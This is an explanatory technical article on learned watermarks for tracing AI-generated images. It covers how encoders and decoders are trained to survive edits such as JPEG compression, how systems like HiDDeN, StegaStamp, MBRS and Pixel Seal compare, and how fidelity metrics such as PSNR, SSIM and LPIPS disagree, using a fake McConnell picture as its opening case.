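# Robustness and fidelity in learned watermarks for tracing AI-made and AI-edited content

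## What is a learned watermark, and what is it for?

A learned watermark is a string of bits that one neural network hides in an image, recording or other artefact, and that a second network reads back later. Ideally nobody can see or hear it. Companies that run image generators add these marks so that someone who finds a picture months later, on another website and in another file format, can still tell that their system produced or altered it. Digital watermarks have an older use in copyright. A film distributor can put a different mark in each copy it sends out, then use the mark in a leaked copy to identify the recipient who leaked it. The watermark is called "learned" because engineers train the two networks together on large numbers of images, instead of designing the hiding method by hand as they once did.

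### Four ways to trace one picture

On 7 July 2026 an account on X posted a picture that appeared to show Mitch McConnell, the senior US senator from Kentucky, on life support. McConnell had gone into hospital after an emergency call on 14 June and had mostly stayed out of public view since. People shared screenshots of the picture across Reddit and X, according to TNW's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. Payne (2026) ran the picture through OpenAI's public checking tool for the fact-checking site Lead Stories and reported the result in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*. The tool found SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google DeepMind developed. The watermark could identify an OpenAI picture because OpenAI had adopted SynthID, as it announced seven weeks earlier in *Advancing content provenance for a safer,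 more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

Suppose that all anyone has is a screenshot of a repost. There are four main ways to work out which system made the picture.

One is signed metadata. Under the C2PA standard, which a coalition of technology and media companies maintains, the generator attaches a record called Content Credentials to the file. The software computes a hash of the content (a short number that changes if the content changes) and signs the record cryptographically, so that a later reader can check whether anyone has tampered with either. The record can include the issuing company, the model and the time of generation to the second, as a sample result in OpenAI's developer guide *Content provenance* shows. But the record is stored in the file and not in the pixels, so a screenshot doesn't carry it. OpenAI also warns in its help pages that converting or sharing a file can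 remove the record.

A company can also leave the picture untouched and keep a fingerprint of it, a short list of numbers computed so that near-identical pictures get near-identical lists. The company stores a fingerprint of every picture it generates and later searches the database for a close match. A screenshot looks almost the same as the original, so its fingerprint should be close too. The weaknesses are cost and false matches. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), the Google DeepMind paper on the mark in the McConnell picture, explored this method and found that false matches are more common than missed ones. False matches also increase as the database grows, so a company may have to delete old fingerprints after a set time. Anyone who wants to search also needs access to that company's database.

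A classifier needs no preparation by the generator. Its developers train it on examples of AI-made and other pictures, and it returns a score for any new picture. People make similar judgements by eye. Payne also listed tangled tubes, waxy skin, distorted monitors and a vague hand. Such judgements can go badly wrong. Within a week social media users were calling another McConnell picture, released on 12 July, AI-generated or recycled from 2023. McCullough (2026), in *No, Mitch McConnell photo is not AI or from 2023*, reports that forensic experts found no evidence of AI generation. People made that mistake, not software, but a classifier faces the same difficulty because it must work from whatever traces the generator happened to leave.

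The remaining option is a watermark, a signal that the generator's owner deliberately adds to the pixels. A screenshot copies the pixels with the signal largely intact, which is how the McConnell mark survived reposting. That is only one picture, though, and screenshots are a mild test. Nobody counted the fakes whose marks had faded by the time a fact-checker looked. A watermark also carries less information than a metadata record, which is one reason OpenAI attaches both to its images. TNW points out that pictures from open-source models and from companies outside the scheme carry no SynthID mark.

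### Why guessing is not provenance

Provenance is the record of where an artefact came from and how it was changed. Attribution is narrower and means naming the particular model, company or user behind the artefact. Gowal and colleagues object to the tendency in public debate to conflate both with the question "is this AI?"

Their objection holds even for a perfect classifier. It would label the McConnell picture "AI-made", which establishes that no camera took it but not which of many generators produced it. A fact-checker would not know which company to ask, and the companies would not know whose safeguards failed. Also, neither "AI-made" nor "not AI-made" accurately describes a real photograph whose background a model has replaced, whereas a provenance record can list the photograph and the edit separately.

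Gowal and colleagues add that classifiers are generally less reliable, and they expect tracing by detection alone to get harder as generators improve. This forecast comes from a company with a watermark to promote, but the reasoning is plausible. A classifier depends on differences between generated and ordinary pictures, and developers of generators are working to remove those differences, whereas they keep a watermark deliberately.

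Classifiers have the advantage that they can be tried on anything, whereas metadata, fingerprints and watermarks all require the generator's maker to have taken part beforehand. When a picture comes from a model whose maker did not, a classifier's guess may be the only evidence available.

A watermark gives only partial provenance. According to OpenAI, its watermark shows that one of its tools probably processed the content, but not whether the tool made the whole picture or only edited it. The watermark also does not identify the user.

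### The parts of a watermarking system

The *cover* is the artefact before the watermark is added, here the hospital picture as it left the image generator. The *payload* is the bit string that the watermark carries, such as a 20-bit customer number, which can distinguish about a million customers. The *encoder* is the network that writes the payload into the cover and returns a picture that looks the same. The *decoder* is the network that takes a reposted copy and returns its best estimate of the payload.

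In symbols, let *x* be the cover, *c* the payload, *f* the encoder and *g* the decoder, and let *τ* stand for whatever happens to the picture in between, such as compression or cropping. The designer wants two things:

- *g*(*τ*(*f*(*x*, *c*))) = *c*, meaning that the payload comes back correctly after the edit;
- *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*, *c*)) ≤ *ε*, meaning that the distance *d* between the cover and the marked picture, as a viewer would perceive it, stays under a small limit *ε*.

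In *blind detection*, the decoder receives only the edited copy and must read the mark without access to the cover. Lead Stories had only the picture from X, without the original file or the prompt behind it. A film studio that compares a leaked copy with its own master is doing non-blind detection, which is easier.

Some marks have no payload and can only be present or absent. This is not enough when several companies share a technology such as SynthID, because the mark's presence alone would not distinguish one company's pictures from another's. Gowal and colleagues therefore treat detection and payload reading as separate tasks, and they describe the payload as a way to tell customers apart.

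The bits in the picture are often a longer string than the message itself. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, a survey by Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), distinguishes the message (say, a user number and a date) from this longer string, the codeword, which adds redundancy so that the message can survive a few misread bits. It also distinguishes the key, a secret number that determines where and how the signal is embedded. The key is never part of the message, and outsiders who know the method but lack the key should not be able to write valid marks.

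### The quantities that researchers report

*Fidelity* is how closely the marked artefact resembles the cover to its users. If a designer flips between two versions of a logo and cannot pick out the marked one, fidelity is high for that logo. It may be lower for another logo, because a watermark's pattern is easier to see against flat colour and smooth gradients.

*Robustness* is how reliably the mark can be detected or read after someone modifies the artefact. If the decoder finds a mark in 95 of 100 pictures after a messaging app has compressed them, the mark is fairly robust to that compression, but it may not be robust to rotation. Researchers define the term differently. Cao and colleagues count deliberate removal as a test of robustness and reserve "security" for preventing forgery and misuse, while Gowal and colleagues use "robustness" for everyday changes and put both removal and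 forgery under "security". A claim that a watermark is "robust" therefore needs to come with a list of the edits it withstands and a statement of whether anyone was trying to defeat the mark.

*Capacity* is the number of payload bits a mark can carry under given limits on fidelity and robustness. SynthID-O, the version of SynthID that Google offers to partners, carries 136 bits in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. The definition includes the limits because a visible mark, such as a barcode printed across the picture, could store far more.

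Two measures show how well a decoder recovers the payload, and they can differ widely for the same system. *Bit accuracy* is the share of individual payload bits that the decoder reads correctly. *Payload accuracy* is the share of marked artefacts whose whole payload is recovered without error. If a decoder reads each bit of a 136-bit payload correctly 99% of the time, and errors are independent, the chance of getting all 136 right is 0.99 to the power of 136, or about 25%. At 99.9% bit accuracy, the chance is about 87%. A system with 99% bit accuracy may therefore identify the right customer much less than 99% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real errors are not independent and redundancy in the codeword can repair some of them.

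Two rates measure how well a detector works. The *true positive rate* is the share of marked artefacts that the detector calls marked, so flagging 980 of 1,000 marked pictures gives 98%. The *false positive rate* is the share of unmarked artefacts that it calls marked, so flagging 100 of 100,000 ordinary photographs gives 0.1%. Both are needed, because a detector that flags everything has a perfect true positive rate. Gowal and colleagues compare systems at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a platform that checked ten million unmarked photographs a day would wrongly flag ten thousand of them.

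In October 2026, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said otherwise. If the denials were accurate, these were false positives. Google updated the detector after the investigation. These five cases are not enough to calculate a false positive rate, which would also require knowing how many unmarked images the detector had examined.

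### Where the mark goes in

A *post-hoc watermark* goes into a finished artefact, whatever produced it. For instance, a separate encoder can add a faint pattern to a picture after the image generator has finished. An *in-generation watermark* goes in while the model is making the artefact. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a picture. The provider can give the starting noise a secret structure that a detector can later recover from the picture.

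Cao and colleagues favour marking during generation. They argue that a traditional mark is exposed to geometric changes such as rotation because it is added after the picture is complete. But the timing itself does not seem to be the problem, since a designer can train a post-hoc encoder to cope with rotation, and Gowal and colleagues include rotations and flips among the 30 basic edits in their tests. They chose a post-hoc mark largely for practical reasons: Google has many generators and keeps replacing them, and one separate encoder can serve them all. However, a post-hoc mark always changes the picture a little, while some in-generation methods can avoid any loss of quality. The survey classes SynthID as an in-generation system. For images, its developers' account is the better guide, and they describe an encoder that works on finished pictures.

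All of these are content watermarks, meaning that the evidence is in the picture or recording. Other watermarks protect the model itself, specifically its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The owner of a classifier might train it to give prearranged odd answers to a secret set of inputs, then try those inputs on a competitor's product to see whether it is a stolen copy. A content watermark is instead used to check whether a particular model made a picture or recording. The two are easy to confuse because some in-generation methods also alter a generator's weights so that every picture comes out marked. Those are still content watermarks, since the detector examines the picture without needing access to the model.

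### From hand-designed marks to trained networks

Andrew Tirkel and Charles Osborne coined the term "digital watermark" in 1992, and the following year they and their colleagues demonstrated a mark that spread a weak signal across an image. The simplest early schemes changed pixel values directly. Others used a Fourier or wavelet transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and hid the bits in the strength of chosen patterns, preferably ones that compression would preserve. A person had to decide where the signal should go and which edits it should withstand. From about 2017, researchers began to leave these decisions to neural networks. Jamie Hayes, later a core contributor to *SynthID-Image*, and George Danezis published an early encoder and decoder that year. In 2018, Zhu and colleagues trained an encoder and decoder together, applying edits such as cropping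 and compression between the two networks. Gowal and colleagues write that learned watermarks promise to carry more bits and better resist removal. They also warn that a neural decoder has the weaknesses of other neural networks, including a tendency to misread pictures that an attacker has altered in tiny, carefully chosen ways.

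## How do an encoder and a decoder learn to hide a message?

Learned watermarks are possible because neural networks are sensitive to tiny, carefully chosen changes in their input. By 2018 researchers knew that such changes could make an image classifier give a chosen wrong answer, even after someone printed and photographed the picture. Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *HiDDeN* that if an invisible pattern can push a network into a mistake, it should be possible to train a network to read a message from one. The encoder and decoder learn the pattern together through many thousands of small corrections.

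### One training step

A training step starts with a photograph and a string of random bits. Because the bits are random, the decoder cannot succeed by memorising which message goes with which picture. The encoder takes in both and returns a *residual*, an array of small positive and negative numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. The software then adds the residual to the photograph:

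*x_w* = *x* + *α* · *w*

Here *x* is the cover, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and *w* is the residual, with values between −1 and 1. *α* sets the strength of the mark, and *x_w* is the marked picture. If a pixel has a red value of 0.60, the residual there is 0.05 and *α* is 0.2, then the marked pixel has a red value of 0.61.

Engineers can change the watermark's strength, *α*, after training. When Wu, Zeng and Lu (2026), in *ARIW-Framework*, lowered it from 1.0 to 0.2, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, a logarithmic measure on which higher means less pixel change) rose from about 42 to 50 decibels on one set of photographs. But the share of bits that the decoder read correctly after JPEG compression fell from 99.7% to 75.8%. Raising the strength too far can also make the message harder to read. Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026), in *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*,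 found that doubling the trained strength did this even in unedited pictures. They point out that a strong mark pushes some pixel values out of the valid range, where the software cuts them off.

Next the software applies a simulated distortion, such as a random crop, a rotation, a blur or a change of brightness. The decoder receives the damaged picture and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each bit, where 0.9 means "probably a 1". In everyday use the software rounds these numbers to get the payload. During training it keeps the fractions, because they show how wrong each guess was. A common way to score them is the *message loss*, known as binary cross-entropy:

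*L_msg* = −(1/*n*) · Σ [ *c_k* · log *p_k* + (1 − *c_k*) · log(1 − *p_k*) ]

The sum runs over the *n* bits of the payload. *c_k* is the true value of bit *k*, and *p_k* is the decoder's output for it. If the true bit is 1, an output of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, an uncertain 0.5 adds 0.69, and a confident mistake of 0.1 adds 2.30.

The software now works out how a slight increase in each adjustable number in both networks would change the loss. These rates of change form the *gradient*. The calculation runs backwards from the loss, through the decoder, the distortion and the addition, into the encoder. An optimiser then moves every number a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The decoder gets better at reading damaged marks, and the encoder at writing marks that stay readable after damage. If a bit sits in one corner and a random crop removes that corner, the resulting updates push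 the encoder to spread the bit more widely.

With the message loss alone, the mark would be readable and ugly. Designers usually add two more terms. The *perceptual loss*, *L_perc*, measures how far the marked picture is from the cover. Its simplest version is the mean squared error, the average of the squared pixel differences. The *adversarial loss*, *L_adv*, comes from a third network, the *discriminator*, which trains alongside the other two to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones. The encoder's loss falls when the discriminator mistakes a marked picture for an unmarked one. The total is a weighted sum:

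*L* = *λ_perc* · *L_perc* + *λ_adv* · *L_adv* + *λ_msg* · *L_msg*

The engineer chooses each weight *λ*. In their watermarking experiments, Zhu and colleagues used weights of 1 for the message loss, 0.7 for the pixel difference and 0.001 for the adversarial loss. Weights are hard to compare between systems because each loss has its own scale. Combining these three kinds of loss is still common. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine an image loss, a message loss and an adversarial loss in *Learning Generalizable and Efficient Image Watermarking via Hierarchical Two-Stage Optimization*, and train against 18 kinds of simulated distortion.

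### Why training can collapse

The terms of this sum conflict. If the residual is all zeros, the perceptual score is perfect and the discriminator has nothing to detect, but the decoder gets only half the bits right, by chance. At the other extreme, an encoder could write the payload as large black and white squares, which would survive almost anything. Gowal and colleagues call it trivial to make a robust mark with a large payload if the mark may be visible. Useful marks lie between these extremes. Souček, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) write in *Pixel Seal* that, without precise tuning, a model frequently either fails to hide the information or hides it so well that the decoder cannot recover it.

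The empty mark is probably the bigger danger early on. An untrained decoder guesses at random, so its errors give the encoder little consistent guidance about what to write. Meanwhile, the perceptual loss clearly pushes the encoder to shrink the residual from the first step. Once the residual is close to zero, the decoder has nothing to learn from and training stalls.

In *StegaStamp*, Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2019) dealt with this by changing the loss weights during training. They kept the weights on all the image losses at zero until the decoder could read the message accurately, then raised them steadily. They also started every simulated distortion at zero strength and increased changes of perspective most slowly, because training was most sensitive to them.

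### What HiDDeN and StegaStamp added

HiDDeN put an encoder, a distortion step, a decoder and a discriminator into one training loop. It hid 30 bits in pictures of 128 by 128 pixels. Its encoder receives a copy of the whole message at every pixel position, so it can write any bit anywhere in the picture. Its decoder averages over the whole picture before outputting the message, so it can accept a crop of any size. A version that Zhu and colleagues trained without the discriminator left visible blemishes.

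The distortions used in training mattered even more. A version trained on undamaged pictures decoded only 50% of the bits correctly after cropping or JPEG compression, which is no better than chance. Another version, trained on simulated JPEG compression, decoded 85% correctly after the real thing. Zhu and colleagues also trained a single model on all their distortions, switching between them from batch to batch. In most tests it did nearly as well as the models trained on just one. A designer could protect a mark against a new kind of damage by simulating it and training again, but this only covers edits that the designer has thought of.

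StegaStamp is a good illustration of how much the list matters. Tancik and colleagues wanted a printed photograph to carry a hidden web link that a phone camera could read. Between encoder and decoder they moved the corners of the picture by up to 10% of its width, as if the camera were at an angle. They also simulated blur, colour shifts, camera noise and JPEG compression. Then they printed marked pictures on an ordinary office printer, photographed them with a phone and compared four versions of the system, each carrying 100 bits:

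| Distortions during training | Bits read correctly from printed photographs |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Colour, noise and JPEG only | 51% |
| Perspective and blur only | 89% |
| All of them | 99% |

Training on colour, noise and JPEG distortions alone worked about as badly here as training with no distortions, because the decoder had never been trained on pictures whose pixels had moved. A rival system, Light Field Messaging, used a network that learned distortions from more than a million photographs of screens. It read 93% of bits from a screen but only 61% from a print. StegaStamp's randomly varied distortions were cruder, but they covered more situations and needed no collection of photographs.

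The encoder also added distracting patterns along the edges of the picture, perhaps because they helped the decoder to locate the picture. Tancik and colleagues reduced these patterns by penalising changes near the edges more heavily, but the finished mark was still sometimes visible in large smooth areas.

### The trouble with JPEG

JPEG is the most common lossy compression on the internet, so a watermark that cannot survive it is of little use. But JPEG includes a rounding step that makes it hard to train against. It divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a set number and rounds the result. If the encoder raises a value from 3.2 to 3.3, it still rounds to 3. The slope of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so the backward calculation multiplies by zero when it reaches this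 step. The decoder can still learn because it comes after the rounding, but the encoder gets no information about its mistakes.

One way to train the networks to withstand JPEG compression is to replace it with an imitation that has usable slopes. HiDDeN's version, JPEG-Mask, deletes the finer patterns in each block, keeping 25 of the 64 for brightness and 9 for each of the two colour channels. StegaStamp uses a curve from Richard Shin and Dawn Song's work on adversarial images that survive JPEG. Near zero, the curve replaces rounding with a cube, so 0.3 becomes 0.027 instead of 0 and the curve still has a slope there. But the networks may learn to withstand the imitation and still fail on real JPEG. In *MBRS* (Jia, Fang and Zhang, 2021), a model trained on JPEG-Mask alone misread 36% of the bits after real JPEG compression at quality 50.

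For each small batch of pictures, MBRS picks at random between real JPEG, simulated JPEG and no distortion. Batches with real JPEG train the decoder on compressed pictures, while the other two kinds train both networks. The encoder keeps changing in a sensible direction during the real JPEG batches because the optimiser carries over part of the encoder's recent updates. With all three kinds of batch, the error rate at JPEG quality 50 fell to 0.004%. *ONRW* (2026) still uses the JPEG layer from MBRS.

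Jia and colleagues credit all three ingredients, but their results suggest the imitation matters least. When they left it out and alternated only between real JPEG and no distortion, the error rate was still 0.0084%.

The first version of the MBRS network wrote each bit into a small area of the image, so a crop could delete a bit completely. Jia and colleagues added a layer that spreads every bit over the whole image. When a crop kept only 3.5% of the image, the error rate was 4% with the extra layer and 46% without it, although the version with the layer carried 30 bits instead of 64.

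Zhang, Karjauv and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Data Hiding Against (JPEG) Compression*, proposed a simpler way round the rounding step. They treat the damage done by JPEG as noise that someone has added to the picture. In symbols, the decoder receives

*x_w* + stop( *T*(*x_w*) − *x_w* )

where *T* is the real compression and "stop" tells the software to treat the bracket as a constant when it runs the calculation backwards. On the forward pass the two copies of *x_w* cancel, so the decoder sees a genuinely compressed picture. On the backward pass the bracket disappears, and the gradient reaches the encoder as though nobody had compressed anything. Engineers call this a *straight-through estimator*.

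This method supplies the wrong gradient, since it rewards the encoder for fine detail that JPEG would erase. It works anyway, probably because the decoder has trained on pictures that were actually compressed and has learned to rely on patterns that survive. At JPEG quality 50, Zhang and colleagues measured an error rate of 12.6%, against 15.9% for an imitation based on Shin and Song's method and 32.8% for JPEG-Mask. Their error rate was still 12% at the much gentler quality of 90, so the underlying system was not strong. The method's greater advantage is convenience, because an engineer can use it without understanding how the compression works, as long as they can run it. Zhang and colleagues also applied it to WebP pictures and two video formats.

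Designers could try to avoid this problem by training the encoder on clean pictures, freezing it, and then training only the decoder on real JPEG. When Bistroń and Piotrowski did this with a 64-bit mark, the decoder's error rate at JPEG quality 75 rose from 29% to 40%, even though that quality was within its training range. Training on blur and colour changes had worked well with the same frozen encoder, so the decoder was able to learn. They argue that the encoder, which was not trained on JPEG, had put the information where compression destroys it, so no decoder could recover it. They tested only one decoder design, but Jia and colleagues had found something similar. In their comparison, the two-stage method had a bit error rate of 34% at quality 50, against 0.08% for mixed training.

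Decoder-only training can still be useful as a last step. Bistroń and Piotrowski note that Video Seal, an earlier system from Meta, improved its reading of compressed video by training the decoder alone after training both networks together. These results suggest that the encoder needs to keep learning while its decoder learns to read compressed pictures, but does not need an accurate gradient from JPEG itself.

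### How Pixel Seal trains without a perceptual loss

Souček and colleagues at Meta published Pixel Seal in December 2025. It hides 256 bits and uses the straight-through estimator for JPEG. Its main difference from earlier methods is that it drops the perceptual loss and trains with only the message loss and the discriminator.

They argue that perceptual losses are a poor measure of what people see. Mean squared error penalizes equal changes in a clear sky and a patch of grass equally, but people notice the one in the sky. An early version of Video Seal had the highest PSNR in their comparison, yet it left small blobs that viewers could easily see. A designer can add more losses to catch such cases, but each one adds another weight to tune.

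Pixel Seal's discriminator, *D*, scores a picture patch by patch. It is trained to score unmarked patches above 1 and marked patches below −1. The encoder is trained to raise the scores of its marked pictures, but the loss for this has a weight of only 0.1, compared with 1 for the message loss. Souček and colleagues found that discriminators that were better at removing visible flaws also made the mark less robust, so they chose one of moderate strength.

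To adjust this balance they introduced a boosting factor, *β*. The discriminator does not see the marked picture itself but an exaggerated version:

*x* + *β* · (*x_w* − *x*)

If *β* is 2.5, a change of 0.01 reaches the discriminator as a change of 0.025, so the encoder has to make smaller changes to avoid detection. A *β* below 1 shrinks the changes the discriminator receives, which allows a stronger mark. The released model uses a *β* of 1, which leaves the changes at their actual size.

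A discriminator can only judge whether a picture looks natural. The encoder might shift the colour of a wall, and the result could look perfectly normal while being unfaithful to the original. That hardly matters for an AI-made picture whose user never sees an unmarked version, but a professional photographer would object. Pixel Seal therefore also limits the mark directly:

*x_w* = *x* + *α* · ( *w* ⊙ JND(*x*) )

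JND stands for "just-noticeable difference", and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. JND(*x*) is a map of the picture with high values where people are unlikely to notice a change, such as along edges, and low values in flat areas. A fixed formula produces the map, so it involves no training.

Training runs in three stages. At first there is only the message loss, and *α* is 1.0, so the mark is plainly visible and easy to read. When the bit accuracy stops improving, the discriminator comes in and *α* gradually falls to 0.2:

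*α* = 0.2 + 0.8 · cos(*πφ*/2)

where *φ* rises from 0 to 1 over the second stage. Halfway through, *α* is still about 0.77, so most of the reduction comes late. In the last stage *α* stays at 0.2, and the designer can fine-tune the model on particular pictures or edits. StegaStamp had also made the message readable before making it invisible, but it did so by raising the weights of the image losses. Pixel Seal turns down the strength of the mark itself.

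Running the encoder on millions of pixels would be too slow, so most systems shrink the picture to a small fixed size, such as 256 by 256 pixels, compute the residual there, and enlarge the residual to fit the original. Enlarging can smear the mark from an edge into the flat area beside it, and flaws that were invisible at the small size may become obvious. The decoder also receives pictures unlike those it trained on, because training didn't include enlarging the residual and then shrinking the marked picture.

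Souček and colleagues include these resizing steps in the training loop. The encoder and decoder still work at 256 by 256, but the JND map, the discriminator and the simulated distortions operate on the larger picture, with sides of up to 768 pixels. Running the discriminator at the larger size adds computation only during training. Computing the map at full size adds some computation each time someone marks a picture, but far less than running the whole encoder at that size would.

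### Which parts of Pixel Seal matter

Souček and colleagues retrained the model with one thing changed at a time to find out what each part contributes, and tested each version on 100 photographs. "Combined edits" in the table means a crop, a change of brightness and JPEG compression together. The visibility score comes from a model that Meta fitted to its own user study. Lower scores are better, and at a score of 1, three-quarters of viewers would notice the difference from the original.

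| Version | Bit accuracy, unedited | Bit accuracy, geometric edits | Bit accuracy, combined edits | PSNR (dB) | Visibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal (*β* = 1) | 100% | 93% | 94% | 47.0 | 0.44 |
| *β* = 0.5 | 100% | 95% | 96% | 46.2 | 0.56 |
| *β* = 2.5 | 99% | 90% | 86% | 50.1 | 0.30 |
| Mean squared error added, weight 0.1 | 99% | 92% | 91% | 47.1 | 0.41 |
| Mean squared error added, weight 1.0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | – | – |
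| No discriminator | 100% | 95% | 97% | 44.9 | 0.96 |
| No JND map | 100% | 93% | 97% | 43.1 | 1.34 |
| *α* = 0.2 from the start | 50% | 50% | 50% | – | – |
| Discriminator from the start | 50% | 50% | 50% | – | – |
| Training at 256 × 256 only | 97% | 81% | 68% | 46.8 | 0.45 |

The case for dropping the perceptual loss is weaker than the phrase "adversarial-only training" in the paper's title might suggest. Adding a little mean squared error made almost no difference, and the visibility score improved slightly, from 0.44 to 0.41. Dropping the loss does save designers from having to choose its weight, which they could get wrong: with a weight of 1.0, the model learned nothing.

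The JND map does more than any other part to hide the mark. Removing it triples the visibility score to 1.34, while removing the discriminator raises the score to 0.96. The map is a hand-made approximation of human vision, so Pixel Seal still relies on one, but uses it to limit the mark rather than to calculate a loss.

The three rows at 50% show runs that collapsed to an empty or unreadable mark. Souček and colleagues stopped those runs after 100 passes through the training data without improvement. The results strongly favor the staged schedule, at least with this network and these settings. Souček and colleagues also say that the schedule makes training repeatable from different random starting points. The table gives only one result for each version, which is not enough to confirm this, and small gaps such as 0.41 against 0.44 may be chance.

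High-resolution training improved robustness the most. Accuracy after combined edits rose from 68% to 94%, while the visibility score hardly changed. This fits what StegaStamp found with printed photographs, that a decoder reads best when its training includes everything that will happen to the picture. For most systems, that includes their own resizing.

Other designers have not settled on one approach. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) also omits perceptual losses and relies on a discriminator, but its encoder writes the mark into an image generator's compressed internal representation, before that representation becomes pixels. Wu and colleagues keep two image losses and two message losses, but like Pixel Seal, they multiply the residual by a map that directs the mark towards textured areas. Their map comes from the picture's gradients.

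## How is the loss of fidelity measured?

Designers can measure how much a finished encoder alters a picture by computing a score from the pixels or by asking people to look. Most papers report scores, which are easy to compute and repeatable, but no formula reliably predicts what people will notice. Designers disagree about which image losses to use in training for the same reason. Sound, text and designed molecules need their own measures, but four scores are common for still images.

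### The usual scores

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error between the cover and the marked picture:

MSE = (1/*N*) · Σ (*x_i* − *y_i*)²

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

Here *x_i* is a pixel value in the cover, *y_i* is the same pixel's value in the marked picture, and *N* is the number of values. MAX is the largest value a pixel can have, usually 255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, MAX is 1 and drops out of the formula, as in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026). The typical change halves with each 6-decibel (dB) increase in PSNR. *Tell-Tale Watermarks for Explanatory Reasoning in Synthetic Media Forensics* (2025) gives 30 to 50 dB as the usual range for satisfactory quality. Across that range, the typical change falls from about 8 brightness levels at 30 dB to 0.8 at 50 dB.

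SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and texture in small windows across the two pictures and averages the results into a score, which is 1 for identical pictures.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both pictures through a neural network already trained to analyse images. It measures how much the network's internal responses differ, so a lower score is better.

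The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two collections of pictures. It summarises a network's responses to each collection by their average and spread, then measures the distance between the two summaries. Researchers can therefore use it on in-generation watermarks, where no unmarked cover exists. It can also reflect a loss of variety among a model's pictures.

### What an average leaves out

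At 40 dB, MAX² is 10,000 times the mean squared error, so the mean squared error is 65,025 / 10,000, or about 6.5. Its square root gives a typical change of 2.55 out of 255 brightness levels, or 1%. Few people would notice that much fine noise spread through a photograph of a hedge.

Now take a single-channel (greyscale) picture of 512 by 512 pixels and brighten one patch of 16 by 16 pixels by 20 levels, leaving the rest alone. The patch has 256 of the picture's 262,144 pixels, and each contributes a squared error of 400:

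MSE = 256 · 400 / 262,144 ≈ 0.39

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(65,025 / 0.39) ≈ 52 dB

This picture scores 12 dB higher than the one with the noisy hedge, yet the patch could be a plainly visible square if it sits in a clear sky. Changing 39% of the pixels by a single level each would give the same score, and probably nobody would notice the change. SSIM has a similar weakness because it also averages over the whole picture, and the patch covers only 0.1% of it.

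Real watermarks can fail in this way. Souček and colleagues marked 1,000 AI-generated pictures with nine systems, including Adobe's TrustMark, Microsoft's InvisMark and Meta's Watermark Anything Model (WAM). The table shows seven of these systems. The last column is Meta's visibility score, on which most viewers would notice a difference of 1.

| System | PSNR (dB), higher is better | SSIM, higher is better | LPIPS, lower is better | Visibility score, lower is better |
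|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Seal 0.0 | 53.7 | 0.9989 | 0.0039 | 1.07 |
| TrustMark-P | 49.0 | 0.9908 | 0.0018 | 0.19 |
| Pixel Seal | 48.9 | 0.9905 | 0.0013 | 0.34 |
| InvisMark | 46.6 | 0.9823 | 0.0020 | 0.26 |
| MBRS | 46.3 | 0.9928 | 0.0049 | 1.59 |
| TrustMark-Q | 43.3 | 0.9886 | 0.0022 | 1.66 |
| WAM | 41.4 | 0.9760 | 0.0344 | 0.95 |

Video Seal 0.0, the early version that left blobs, has the best PSNR and SSIM. InvisMark and MBRS are within 0.3 dB of each other in PSNR, and MBRS has the higher SSIM, but MBRS does far worse on the visibility score. LPIPS agrees with the visibility score on that pair, but it rates WAM as much worse than TrustMark-Q, while the visibility score ranks them in the opposite order. The visibility score is itself a model's prediction, so it isn't enough on its own to settle these disagreements.

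Individual pictures can differ even more. *Beyond Bit Matching* (2026) shows two marked pictures with nearly equal PSNRs, 36.9 and 37.3 dB, but LPIPS values of 0.178 and 0.005. Its figures also show each residual multiplied by ten, which exposes patterns that the PSNR does not reveal.

### More scores, more disagreement

Some researchers use scores that model human vision more closely. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) relies mainly on FLIP, which estimates the differences a person would see when flipping between two pictures. It also reports ColorVideoVDP, which models how people see brightness and colour on a particular display and gives a score of up to 10. The three researchers work for a company that built none of the watermarks they tested.

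The newer scores also conflict. The hand-designed watermark DWT-DCT-SVD had a PSNR of 39.1 dB, against 45.9 dB for Pixel Seal at its default strength, and its LPIPS was about sixteen times worse. Yet their ColorVideoVDP scores were nearly equal, at 9.90 and 9.88. The choice of pictures may explain part of the disagreement, because Kazempourradi and colleagues computed ColorVideoVDP on only 32 of their 85 pictures to save time.

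*MT-Mark* (2025) argues for ColorVideoVDP on the grounds that PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS do not fully capture subtle shifts in colour. The argument is reasonable, but MT-Mark's own watermark had the best ColorVideoVDP result in the comparison. With half a dozen metrics available, developers can often find one that favours their own method.

*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports another problem with LPIPS. For very faint marks, it was worse than older hand-made models of vision at capturing how busy texture hides small changes and how the eye's sensitivity depends on the brightness of the surroundings.

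All the scores so far, except FID, require the cover image. *WARP* (2026), a benchmark of image watermarks, adds CLIP-IQA, a learned score that rates an image without a reference. One version of HiDDeN had middling PSNR and SSIM but the lowest CLIP-IQA of any system tested, which suggests its watermark left flaws that the pixel comparisons missed. *WARP* concludes that no single score is enough to measure fidelity.

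Engineers at Meta reached a similar view after seeing noticeable flaws in marked videos that scored well on SSIM and on VMAF, a score commonly used to tune video compression (*Video invisible watermarking at scale*, 2025). They fixed the problem by trying different settings and having crowdsourced workers inspect the results.

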